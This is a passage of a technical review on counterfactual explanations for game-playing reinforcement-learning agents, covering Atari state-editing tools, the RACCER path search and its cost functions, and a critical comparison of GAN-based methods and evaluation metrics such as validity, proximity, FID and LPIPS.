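Atari game programs also keep a compact description of the objects in the game, but it is hard to access because the standard emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs the original programs, whose source code isn't public. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) therefore reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game, export its state, change it and resume play.

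Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to change the Amidar score and enemies. They preferred it to editing pixels because the game draws the altered scene itself, so the picture always matches the underlying state. They also used it in Breakout, where players try to open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them. When they moved the tunnel sideways, the bright area on the saliency map didn't reliably move with it, which counts against the popular claim that agents aim at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues tested the same claim through the agent's behaviour. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a nearly complete tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit that brick. The agent quickly hit the last brick in one column near the centre, but took about equally long for most of the other columns.

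In these experiments, as in the self-driving study described earlier, researchers chose an edit and observed the response. Researchers could also use Toybox to search for counterfactual states by trying edits in the order STACHE does, but neither Atrey and colleagues nor Tosch and colleagues did this.

The frame stack makes such a search harder, because editing the current state produces one new frame and the agent needs four. A researcher could make the edit a few frames earlier and let the game run, but the game may undo it. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that its enemies probably follow a fixed table of positions, so a moved enemy would "teleport" to the next position in the table. They wrote alternative rules that move an enemy from wherever it is, but the agent is then playing a slightly different game from the one it learned.

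Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, kept the original games and overwrote the console's memory while the games ran. This requires knowing what each memory cell does. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the program doesn't use that value and replaces it at the next step. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, so a computer can easily try all 32,640 ways to change one byte, but there are about 529 million ways to change two. It makes more sense to search only the cells whose meaning is known, though this can't change anything that isn't in memory, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo.

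A counterfactual search should be able to find a dependence that HackAtari has already revealed in Pong agents. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, and an agent's average result fell from winning by 16 points to losing by almost 13. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the opponent normally follows the ball, so agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. A saliency map highlights the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to play as a person would. Moving only the opponent's paddle in a single state and checking whether the agent's action changes would directly test its dependence on that paddle.

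The newest tool, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), makes large searches of this kind practical. It reimplements more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, and a program can change positions and velocities between any two steps. It ran at least a million steps per second in the 15 games measured. At that speed, the game would take about a second to process the 1.3 million edits at distance 3 from the earlier calculation, though running the agent would probably take longer. But the copies aren't exact, and even small differences can disrupt an agent trained on the original emulator. Researchers therefore have to train a new agent in JAXtari and can't use the tool to explain one they already have.

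Object edits also tend to create states that look ordinary but could never arise in play. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested agents on such states in their own copy of Amidar. The player in this game earns points by covering every segment of track. In one test, they marked one segment as already covered at the start of the game. This left the player slightly less to do, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level. After edits like this, agents mostly stood still.

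If the agent's action changes after such an edit, the edited object may be a reason for the original action, or the agent may be reacting badly to an unfamiliar screen. Several irrelevant edits of the same size would help to tell these cases apart, because a confused agent should change its action after many of them. Searching over sequences of actions instead produces only states reachable in play, but this took Gajcin and colleagues between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation for the bike-sharing agent.

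## Can the counterfactual state be reached from the original one?

Two states can be nearly identical even when the move from one to the other can't be undone, as in the chess example. The distance between two pictures is the same in both directions, but the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other can depend on the direction. For example, Pacman can eat a pill in one action, but no action puts it back.

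In Taxi-v3, one of the gridworlds on which Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE, the number of edits between two states can differ greatly from the number of actions needed to get from one to the other. Suppose the taxi and the passenger are both at the top left landmark, and the destination is the top right one. Moving the passenger to the bottom left landmark is a single edit. In the game, it takes ten actions, because the taxi has to pick up the passenger, drive down four cells, drop the passenger off and drive back up. Changing the destination is also a single edit, but no action in the game can do it.

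States that look very different can also be close together. When Pacman eats the last pill, a full new maze appears, so one action changes much of the screen. Chance also affects how far apart states are. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version of Frozen Lake, a small grid with some icy squares, in which a move from an icy square fails half the time. Moving one square from an icy square therefore takes two attempts on average.

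Whether the counterfactual state can be reached matters most when people read the explanation as advice. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a player of the strategy game StarCraft who asks why an agent isn't attacking. A helpful answer is that attacking will be the best decision once the player has built an army. The player can act on this because building an army is a move in the game.

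Whether a state counts as reachable depends on who can change the world. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that reacts to the colour of a pallet. A worker who learns this can swap the pallet, so a counterfactual state with a different pallet is good advice for the worker even if the robot's own actions can't reach it. In an Atari game nobody can move the ghosts by hand, so only the player's actions, the game's rules and chance can lead to a new state.

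### Three costs of a path

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, search for a path instead of a picture. Their method, whose name stands for "Reachable And Certain Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning", looks for a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from the query state to a state where the agent chooses the target action. Each path has three costs between 0 and 1, and lower is better:

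length cost = n / (maximum number of actions)

policy cost = 1 − π(a₁|s₀) × π(a₂|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ₋₁)

chance cost = 1 − (simulations in which the agent ends up choosing a′) / (all simulations)

Here s₀ is the query state, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states along the path. Gajcin and Dusparic call the three costs reachability, fidelity and stochastic certainty. These names are confusing because a high "fidelity" means the path is improbable.

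They justify the policy cost with a gridworld in which an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. An explanation might show that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key. They argue that this misrepresents the agent's behaviour if it always prefers the blue key. The chance cost covers events outside anyone's control. Gajcin's thesis gives the example of a treatment with a 10% chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of moderate recovery. If a moderately recovered patient could also go home, explaining a patient's stay in hospital by showing only the full recovery would be misleading.

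RACCER adds up the costs, with weights α, β and γ that express how much each one matters:

L = α × length cost + β × policy cost + γ × chance cost

In an example with a limit of 20 actions and weights of 1, one path has two actions, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and 8 of 10 simulations succeed. Another path has a single action with a probability of 0.1, and it always succeeds.

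| | Length cost | Policy cost | Chance cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58 | 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 | 0.88 |
| One action | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | 1 − 10/10 = 0.00 | 0.95 |

RACCER would choose the two-action path, although the other is shorter and more reliable. One more failed simulation would raise the two-action path's total to 0.98 and reverse the choice, and with only ten simulations, that could easily happen by chance. A user who cared more about reliability could also reverse the choice by raising γ above 1.35.

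The sum penalises path length twice, because every extra action also multiplies the path's probability by a number below 1. If each action has a probability of 0.7, going from one action to three raises the length cost by 0.10 and the policy cost by 0.36. So the policy cost discourages long paths more than the length cost does, at least until the path is so improbable that another action makes little difference. With the average probability per action (the geometric mean), the policy cost would not rise just because a path is longer.

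The probabilities are also somewhat artificial. Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on deep Q-learning agents, which estimate the total future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent has no real action probabilities when it isn't exploring, so RACCER creates them by applying a softmax to the estimates. Suppose the agent estimates one of six actions at 8 and the other five at 7. It always takes the best action, but the softmax gives that action a probability of only 0.35. Two such choices in a row have a policy cost of 0.88, even though the agent is certain to make them. If the designer had multiplied all the game's rewards by ten, the agent could behave identically, but the policy cost of the same path would be almost zero.

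The chance cost has a different limitation, which is that each simulation repeats the same sequence of actions, whatever happens along the way. A person who slipped on the ice would try again, so the chance cost can make a path seem less reliable than it would be for someone who can react. A low chance cost also doesn't guarantee that the path leads to the state shown in the explanation, because a simulation counts as a success whenever the agent chooses the target action at the end, even if the final state looks quite different.

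### Searching the tree of actions

The exact number of actions between two states is the length of the shortest path through all the transitions the game allows, and finding it is far too expensive in a large game. Even with six actions to choose from, there are about 3.7 million billion sequences of length 20. RACCER therefore explores only the more promising ones:

1. Start a tree that contains only the query state.
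2. Follow the branches from there to a state with no branches yet, choosing an action at each step by the rule below.
3. Try every available action in that state and add the resulting states to the tree. If chance affects the result, sample from the possible outcomes.
4. Calculate the three costs for each new state, running the simulations for the chance cost.
5. Update the average values of the branches that led there.
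6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, 300 times in Gajcin and Dusparic's tests.
7. Discard every state in which the agent doesn't choose the target action, and return the cheapest of the rest.

The rule in step 2 is UCT, short for "Upper Confidence Bound applied for Trees", which is common in game-playing programs. It picks the action with the highest

Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Q(n, a) is the average value found so far after taking action a at point n of the tree, N(n) is the number of visits to that point, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search tried a there. The square root is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. After ten visits to n, it is about 1.5 for an action tried once and 0.7 for one tried five times. The constant C sets the weight of this bonus.

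Gajcin and Dusparic probably list all three weights as −1 because UCT maximises value, whereas a good path has a low cost. Minimising L with those weights would favour long, improbable and unreliable paths, but maximising L is the same as minimising the cost with weights of 1.

The costs guide the search towards short, probable and reliable paths, but they guide it towards the target action only if some simulations already succeed. The filter in step 7 ensures that the final result is valid. If no state in the tree passes the filter, the method produces no explanation.

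With six actions, it takes 259 repetitions to try every sequence of up to four actions, assuming chance plays no part. A budget of 300 therefore doesn't reach much deeper, let alone the limit of 20 actions, unless the search concentrates on a few branches. Even 20 actions would be a tight limit in Atari games, where an agent typically acts about 15 times a second. They would last a little over a second, which is long enough to dodge a shot in Space Invaders but not to clear a column of aliens. However, any state found this way would come with four consistent frames, because the game would have produced them all.

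### The comparison with GANterfactual-RL

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the method that translates states from one action to another, in two small worlds, a 5-by-5 gridworld and Frozen Lake. In the gridworld, an agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot. The agent can chop them down, but they may grow back. Coverage here is the percentage of queries for which the method returned any state.

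| | Gridworld, GANterfactual-RL | Gridworld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Length cost | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Policy cost | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Chance cost | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER appears to do best on everything except coverage, though several of these results follow from how the methods and measures work. Its validity must be 1.0 because it discards every invalid state, and its states must be realistic because the game produces them. Its policy cost of 0.79 looks poor for a method designed to minimise it, but the softmax may account for much of that.

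A fairer comparison is the share of all queries for which each method gave a valid answer. In the gridworld, that share is 75% for RACCER and 58% for GANterfactual-RL. In Frozen Lake, it is 81% for RACCER and 46% for GANterfactual-RL. RACCER still does better, but by a smaller margin. If the answer also has to be realistic, GANterfactual-RL's share in the gridworld is between 34% and 58%, depending on how much its invalid and unrealistic states overlap.

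The three path costs favour RACCER even more strongly. GANterfactual-RL doesn't produce paths, so Gajcin and Dusparic built a tree of possible play from each query state and looked for the generated state in it. A state they couldn't find got the worst score, 1, on all three costs. GANterfactual-RL's average length cost in the gridworld was 0.98, which suggests that they found only about 2% of its states, if those were about as close as RACCER's. The score of 1 doesn't distinguish between an unreachable state and one the tree missed.

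In Frozen Lake, most of the missing states were probably unreachable. GANterfactual-RL changed 61% of the features on average. An agent can move itself but not the goal or the ice, so changing that many features almost certainly alters one of them. These states still counted as realistic because the test required only an agent and a goal. GANterfactual-RL therefore seems to have passed a weak test of rule consistency but failed almost completely on reachability.

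RACCER's lower coverage is only partly a failure of the search. It returned nothing for 123 of the 500 gridworld queries, but in 80 of those, according to Gajcin and Dusparic, a well-trained agent would never choose the target action. That leaves 43 failures, or 8.6% of the queries. In Frozen Lake, the same explanation covers 72 of the 77 unanswered queries. The other 5 are 1.25% of the 400 queries, not 0.0125% as the RACCER paper states.

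One of their examples of an impossible query involves an agent that never needs to move left because the dragon is in the rightmost column. Someone who asks why the agent doesn't go left would learn a lot from a picture with the dragon on the left. RACCER can't show that picture, because the agent can't move the dragon. GANterfactual-RL could, though the picture would score 1 on every path cost. Requiring reachability suits a player who wants advice, but here it rules out the most obvious explanation.

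Gajcin and Dusparic also tested agents trained for a tenth as long. They expected GANterfactual-RL to do worse because an unfinished agent's choices are less orderly, which makes it harder to learn what the states for each action have in common. Its share of realistic states in the gridworld did fall from 76 to 47%, and its validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20. They conclude that RACCER performed about as well as before. That is true of its costs, but its coverage in Frozen Lake fell from 81 to 44%, so it gave no explanation for more than half of the queries at the stage when a developer is most likely to be looking for faults. An agent that has barely learned the game may hardly use some actions, so there may be no nearby state in which it would choose them.

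### Looking ahead and looking back

RACCER's original search explains the present through a possible future, which Gajcin calls a forward counterfactual: "if the state were to change in this way, the agent would choose a′". A backward counterfactual starts from an earlier state and describes what would have had to happen differently. A forward counterfactual can serve as advice, while a backward one can help locate a mistake. Gajcin also cites research showing that people explain events by imagining changes to the most recent ones, so a backward search should favor recent states.

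Searching forward from an earlier state can find counterfactual states that can't be reached from the original one. In the gridworld with coloured keys and locks, an agent that has picked up the blue key may have no way to put it back. A search that starts before the agent reached the blue key can find a state where the agent carries the red key and heads for the red lock.

RACCER has two variants. RACCER-Advance starts from the query state and tries sequences of future actions, and RACCER-Rewind goes back k steps and tries other sequences from there. Both replace the tree search with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that works on a population of action sequences. In each generation, it combines some sequences, randomly changes others and keeps the best.

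NSGA-II doesn't need weights to rank action sequences. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one, and sequences that no other dominates rank highest. In the worked example, the two-action path has the lower policy cost and the one-action path has the lower length and chance costs, so neither dominates the other. The weighted sum discards the one-action path, but NSGA-II can keep both and let the user choose. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same pair of searches to find "even if" explanations, which are altered states where the agent's action stays the same.

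The policy cost suits neither direction well. In the forward direction, the most probable path is what the agent was already about to do. If the agent is walking to the right and will shoot in two steps, RACCER can answer "why didn't it shoot?" by showing where the agent will be by then. This tells a viewer what the agent does before shooting, but it is closer to a preview of the game than to a reason for the present action.

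The conflict is sharper for backward counterfactuals. If the agent and the game are both deterministic, following the policy from the earlier state leads to the query state, where the agent chose the original action. Every backward counterfactual must then include at least one action that the agent would not have taken, and the policy cost penalises those actions. In a game with chance events, Rewind can avoid this by keeping the agent's actions and changing the outcomes of the chance events. The explanation is then that chance events turned out differently, which may be useful but can't be advice. Gajcin accepts such explanations. Her example is a farming agent that would have advised less watering if the temperature had been higher, from which a farmer can learn that the agent doesn't waste water.

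It also isn't clear that an improbable path is misleading. In the example with two keys, showing the agent with the red key reveals that it goes to the door once it has a key. This would mislead only someone who took it as a prediction that the agent will pick up the red key. And if a person is going to carry out the actions, as Gajcin and Dusparic also suggest, how likely the agent is to choose them matters little. The policy cost makes most sense for a viewer who wants to predict what the agent will do if left alone.

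### Bike-sharing with 250 actions

Gajcin and colleagues put GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER into one Python library, EARL ("Explanations using Alternative Realities for Reinforcement Learning"), and ran them on the simulated bike-sharing network. From 306 states the agent visited, they chose the 100 with the largest gap between the best and worst actions.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
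|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Proximity (higher is closer) | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |

All four methods found an explanation for 99% of the states. For the searches, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent has 250 possible actions and a state that leads to any of the other 249 counts. The agent's next action will often be different anyway, so moving a step or two ahead may be enough.

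The searches produced only plausible states, because a simulator generates every state they return. The 82% for GANterfactual-RL may be too high, because the test checked only three rules about the number of bikes and the capacity of each station. The state also includes the weather and the type of day, so a generated state that replaces a Monday with a weekend could pass all three rules even though moving bikes can't change the day. Gajcin and colleagues don't report the three path costs, so the experiment doesn't show how many of GANterfactual-RL's states could have been reached through play.

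The paper's text and table are inconsistent on proximity. The text gives RACCER a slight advantage, but in the table its tree search has the lowest score and GANterfactual-RL the highest. The scores differ by only about 0.01, so neither version supports a strong conclusion. The tree search changed far fewer features than the other methods, about 12 out of 38, so it must have changed some of them by a lot.

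Even 12 changed features are a lot for someone trying to see why the agent acted differently. A reachable state can't isolate one cause the way an edited state can, because other parts of the environment change while the agent acts. In the bike-sharing network, customers keep renting and returning bikes at every station, and the explanation includes these changes whether or not they affected the agent's choice.

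Searching is also slow, and three minutes is too long to wait for an explanation of a decision someone is watching live. But the 16 hours of training save time only when many explanations are needed, since the tree search could produce about 300 in that time and RACCER-Advance about 1,650. For a developer with a few dozen questions about each new version of an agent, searching takes less time overall.

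The tree search is probably so slow because there are so many actions. If it tries every action at each of its 300 repetitions, as in the original method, it evaluates 75,000 sequences and can search little beyond paths of two actions. RACCER-Advance used 100 sequences in each of 24 generations, or 2,400 in all. Gajcin nevertheless concludes that all versions of RACCER struggle with large action spaces.

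Generating an explanation takes even longer when the simulator is slow. In Gajcin's measurements, ten actions took 0.0008 seconds in the gridworld but about 0.6 seconds on a simulated highway. With 300 repetitions, ten simulations per new state and paths of about three actions, a rough calculation gives four seconds per explanation in the gridworld and 45 minutes on the highway.

### What if there is no simulator?

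Saulières notes that RACCER needs access to the environment's dynamics. It must also be able to return to a chosen state repeatedly, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function for this to the bike-sharing simulator. A real bike-sharing system can't be reset to an earlier state in this way.

Recordings provide some reachable states without a simulator. Any later state in the same recording is reachable from the query state, because the agent reached it. If the agent chooses the target action in that later state, the state is a forward counterfactual with a path the agent actually took, and finding it takes almost no computation. But a recording shows only one future for each state, so it can't supply states on paths the agent didn't take.

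A learned world model could fill that gap by predicting the next state for any action. An ordinary one is enough for advice about the future, because upcoming chance events are unknown and the model can sample from the possibilities. Explaining a past decision requires more, because we need to know what would have happened in that particular episode, with the same chance events. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that current driving models, when given an alternative action, use only what happened before the decision and ignore what the recording shows afterwards. They produce a plausible future for the new action, but not necessarily the one that this episode would have had.

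More recordings don't solve this problem, as *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that a ghost in Pacman turns left or right with equal probability, whatever Pacman does. In one game, the ghost's turn doesn't depend on Pacman. In another, the same random draw sends the ghost the opposite way when Pacman moves differently. Recordings of the two games would look identical, since the ghost turns left half the time after every action. But suppose Pacman went up and the ghost turned left. If Pacman had gone down instead, the ghost would still have turned left in the first game but would have turned right in the second.

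The remedy is to assume that the action and the luck act separately, at least over a short time. The estimate is then simple:

next state under a′ ≈ observed next state + predicted next state under a′ − predicted next state under a

For example, a boat heading north should end up 10 metres north of where it started, but a hidden current also pushes it 3 metres east. For a boat heading east, the model predicts 10 metres east. The formula adds the same 3-metre drift to get 13 metres east, which is right if the current would have pushed the boat equally on either course.

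On four simulated physical systems, this correction raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, using the same world models. It fails when luck changes the strength of the action itself, as with a worn motor, and when a small difference has an abrupt effect, as in a collision. These failures make it risky for games. In Pacman, it should correctly keep the ghost where it really went and move only Pacman, unless the new move would have made the two collide.

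*Look Back* runs a diffusion model in reverse on a frame from the Chrome dinosaur game to find the noise that would have produced it, then generates a new frame from the same noise with a different action. Compared with the real obstacles, those in the new frames had an average pixel error of 2.3, versus 9.6 for the ordinary world model.

This model is meant to train agents by separating the effect of an action from luck. For that purpose, it doesn't matter which of the two Pacman games is the true one. *Look Back* proves that the training signal is right on average under any account of the luck that fits the observed probabilities, although some accounts make it noisier. But an explanation based on the wrong account would be false, because it would place the ghost on the left when it would have been on the right.

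Predicting where another action would have led doesn't show when the agent would have chosen that action. The reverse world model of Singh and colleagues addresses that question, but only with states similar to those in its training data. Another option would be to replace RACCER's simulator with a learned model, run the agent on each predicted state and keep the states where it chooses the target action. The search would then no longer guarantee plausible states, because prediction errors add up over several steps, and the agent would again be reacting to generated images.

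Researchers could use a game emulator to measure how much is lost. The driving study gets its correct answers by rerunning the same simulated world with the alternative action, which is impossible in real traffic. An Atari emulator can do the same by restoring a saved state and its random numbers. Researchers could then give the learned model only the recordings, let it propose paths, and play those paths in the real game to see how often the agent ends up choosing the target action.

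## How are validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility measured and traded off?

Most papers on counterfactual game states report validity, proximity and sparsity, and some also measure how realistic the frames look. Each score means little on its own. For example, a method that returned every query state unchanged would get perfect scores for proximity and sparsity, and its frames would look real, but its validity would be zero.

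### The formulas

Validity is the share of generated states in which the agent chooses the target action. If it does so in N_T out of N states, then

validity = N_T / N

The validity score depends on which states count towards N. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) defines validity as a fraction of the examples that a method returns. This excludes queries for which the method finds no counterfactual, so a method that succeeds only on easy queries can score 100%.

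For images, Huber and colleagues define the other two scores as

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 × S)

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S

S is the number of colour values in the frame (3 × width × height). The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, sums the sizes of the changes. The L0 norm, ‖·‖₀, counts the values that changed, however slightly. An 8-bit colour value can change by at most 255 levels, so both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

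Other papers reverse these directions:

| | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 1 minus the average change (high is good) | Share of values left unchanged (high is good) |
| Samadi and colleagues, SAFE-RL | Average change (low is good) | Share of pixels changed (low is good) |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, RACCER | 1 minus the distance (high is good) | Share of features changed (low is good) |

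In Huber and colleagues' paper, a sparsity of 0.7 therefore means that 30% of the values changed, while in the RACCER paper it means that 70% of the features changed. The RACCER paper also describes sparsity in words as the number of unmodified features, although its formula counts the modified ones.

### A missing ghost and an invisible tint

A colour frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels and 21,168 colour values. One edit to such a frame might remove a ghost of 8 by 8 pixels, changing each of its 64 pixels by 100 levels in all three colour channels. Another might make every pixel one level brighter in each channel, a change nobody could see.

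| | Ghost removed | Whole frame tinted |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed (L0) | 192 | 21,168 |
| Sum of changes (L1) | 19,200 | 21,168 |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | 1,386 | 145 |
| Proximity | 0.9964 | 0.9961 |
| Sparsity (share unchanged) | 0.991 | 0 |

The two edits get almost the same proximity score, although one is the kind of change an explanation needs and the other, the tint, is useless to a viewer. Sparsity clearly favours the useful edit. Euclidean distance favours the tint, because squaring gives one large change more weight than many small ones.

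Proximity is also close to 1 for almost any frame from the same game, because most of the screen never changes. If Ms Pacman and all four ghosts each covered 64 pixels and moved to new places, the edit would change 640 pixels across their old and new positions, and proximity would still be 0.964.

Sparsity has the opposite weakness, since a change of one level counts as much as a change of 200. This is a particular problem for generators that redraw the whole frame. CSE's clipped loss, for example, does not penalize errors of up to two levels, but the L0 norm counts each one as a change.

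### Measuring realism with FID and LPIPS

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception v3, a network trained to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which turns each image into a list of features. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) gives the formula as

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

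Here m_r and m_g are the average features of the real and generated images, C_r and C_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so FID penalises a lack of variety as well as a lack of realism. For example, if the feature averages 5 in real frames with a standard deviation of 2, a generator that always draws the same typical scene has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, which gives an FID of 4.

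There are good reasons to doubt FID for games, even though it often agrees with people's judgement of photographs. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed that matching the mix of ImageNet categories in two sets of images can lower the FID substantially without improving the images. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites further work on FID's limits for images unlike ImageNet, such as portraits. A Pong screen is much further from an ImageNet photograph than a portrait is, and nothing in Inception's training would have made it sensitive to a ball a few pixels wide.

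FID also needs many images, usually more than 50,000 according to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), and smaller samples can inflate the score. Huber and colleagues' test set for Space Invaders started from only 500 states per action, or 3,000 in all.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images. It runs both through a trained network, measures how far their features differ at several layers, and combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A low score means that the images are similar. Samadi and colleagues present LPIPS as a measure of realism, but they compare each counterfactual state with its query state, so an unchanged frame gets a perfect score of 0. Used this way, LPIPS works more like a perceptual version of proximity.

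Neither measure checks the rules of the game. *CEL* (2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods for classifiers of tabular data, scores plausibility by the probability that a model of the data assigns to the altered example. This works well when an example has a dozen features. In a game frame, a second submarine covers so few pixels that it might hardly affect the score. The rule checks used for the gridworlds and the bike-sharing network are more reliable, but someone has to write them for each game.

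### Two sets of results that disagree

Huber and colleagues compared GANterfactual-RL with CSE on five agents. In this table, their sparsity scores are converted to the share of values changed, and the figure for GANterfactual-RL comes first in each cell:

| Agent | Validity | Proximity | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal rewards | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.997 / 0.992 | 27% / 67% |
| Pacman, power pills only | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 30% / 68% |
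| Pacman, survival only | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.995 / 0.992 | 55% / 68% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 3% / 11% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 4% / 6% |

GANterfactual-RL did better on every measure for every agent. Its advantage in validity is larger than the scores suggest, because an agent can choose the target action by chance. If every action were requested equally often, an agent shown frames unrelated to the target action would still choose it 20% of the time in Pacman, which has five actions, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. CSE scored 20 to 28% in Pacman and 17 to 18% in Space Invaders, so in this test its frames did little or nothing to make the agent choose the target action.

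The proximity scores are all above 0.99, but the small gaps between them reflect real differences in how much the frame changed. A proximity of 0.992 corresponds to an average change of about 2 levels per colour value, and 0.997 to about 0.8. For most of the agents, CSE changed the frame more than twice as much in total.

The last column is less informative about the explanations, since it mainly reflects how cleanly each generator redrew the maze. For the Pacman agent with normal rewards, dividing the average change by the share of values changed gives only about three levels per changed value with either method, so most of those changes must have been invisible.

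Huber and colleagues found GANterfactual-RL clearly better than CSE, but Samadi and colleagues obtained very different results. Their benchmark tests CSE, GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL on three agents in each of five environments, and repeats each of the 45 experiments with three random seeds. CSE's validity was 71 to 96% in Pong, 71 to 100% in Space Invaders and 76 to 100% in Ms Pacman. GANterfactual-RL's validity was only 30 to 35% in Space Invaders and 25 to 41% in Ms Pacman.

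The results for a deep Q-learning agent in Space Invaders show how little the measures agree:

| | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (high is good) | 100% | 30% | 46% |
| Pixels changed (low is good) | 53% | 24% | 20% |
| Average change (low is good) | 8.11 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| LPIPS (low is good) | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.001 |
| FID (low is good) | 0.445 | 4.683 | 0.064 |

On validity alone CSE is by far the best method, and on three of the other four measures it is the worst.

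### Why did CSE score so differently?

CSE overfitted in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman and generated the same scenes repeatedly. Validity doesn't measure this, since a program that returned one stored frame per action would also score 100%.

The other measures detect it only weakly. If the average change of 8.11 is on the usual scale from 0 to 255, Huber and colleagues' formula gives a proximity of 0.968, which would look excellent. FID doesn't detect the problem because it compares whole sets of images rather than each frame with its query state. CSE's repeated scenes had a better FID than GANterfactual-RL's frames for all three Space Invaders agents.

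The repeated scenes explain how CSE could reach 100%, but not why it generated them in one set of tests and apparently not in the other. In Space Invaders, it changed 6 to 11% of the values in Huber and colleagues' tests and 53 to 71% of the pixels in Samadi and colleagues' tests. It seems to have failed in opposite ways, staying so close to the query state in the first that the agent's action rarely changed, and discarding the query state in the second.

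Tuning is the most likely cause. Huber and colleagues reused CSE's published code. Samadi and colleagues tried two sizes for each of its three latent spaces and kept the combination with the best results. If they judged results by validity, they would have favoured the versions that draw stock scenes. Neither team mentions searching for a new value of λ, the weight that sets how strongly CSE's generator relies on the action probabilities. A poor value could produce either failure. Training CSE on one agent with several values of λ and plotting validity against the share of pixels changed would test this.

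The agents differed too, since Samadi and colleagues trained new ones with a standard software library. Networks vary in how easily a small disturbance changes their action, so the same generator can have quite different validity on two agents that play equally well. The set of available actions may also matter. Huber and colleagues removed four redundant diagonal moves from Ms Pacman, leaving five actions. If Samadi and colleagues kept all nine, a frame generated for the target "up" could easily make the agent choose "up and right" and count as a failure, even though Ms Pacman would move the same way.

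The copied frames in Huber and colleagues' stacks are a weaker explanation for CSE's low validity, because both methods used copied frames and GANterfactual-RL still reached 70% validity on an agent for which CSE reached 18%. Copying could have hurt GANterfactual-RL in Samadi and colleagues' tests, though, if their agents relied more on motion.

Both papers also compare the researchers' own new method with older methods that they had to retrain, and in both the new method performs better overall. SAFE-RL had higher validity and changed fewer pixels than GANterfactual-RL in all 15 pairings of agent and environment. Its advantage over CSE is less clear, because it changed fewer pixels in all 12 pairings where CSE's training converged but had higher validity in only six of them.

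Some of the benchmark's numbers are also hard to interpret. In the roundabout environment, GANterfactual-RL changed 100% of the pixels, but by an average of only 0.014 for one agent, while SAFE-RL changed 48% by an average of 0.89. The low average seems more likely to come from a difference in scale than from something like the invisible tint. The published pictures show GANterfactual-RL moving cars and fading them out, and a single vanished car should raise the average well above 0.014.

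The realism scores vary even for one method in one game. SAFE-RL's FID in Space Invaders was 0.064 and 0.074 for two of the agents but 7.129 for the third. SAFE-RL's frames for that third agent were closer to the originals than its frames for the other two by average pixel change, but further from them by LPIPS, at 0.209.

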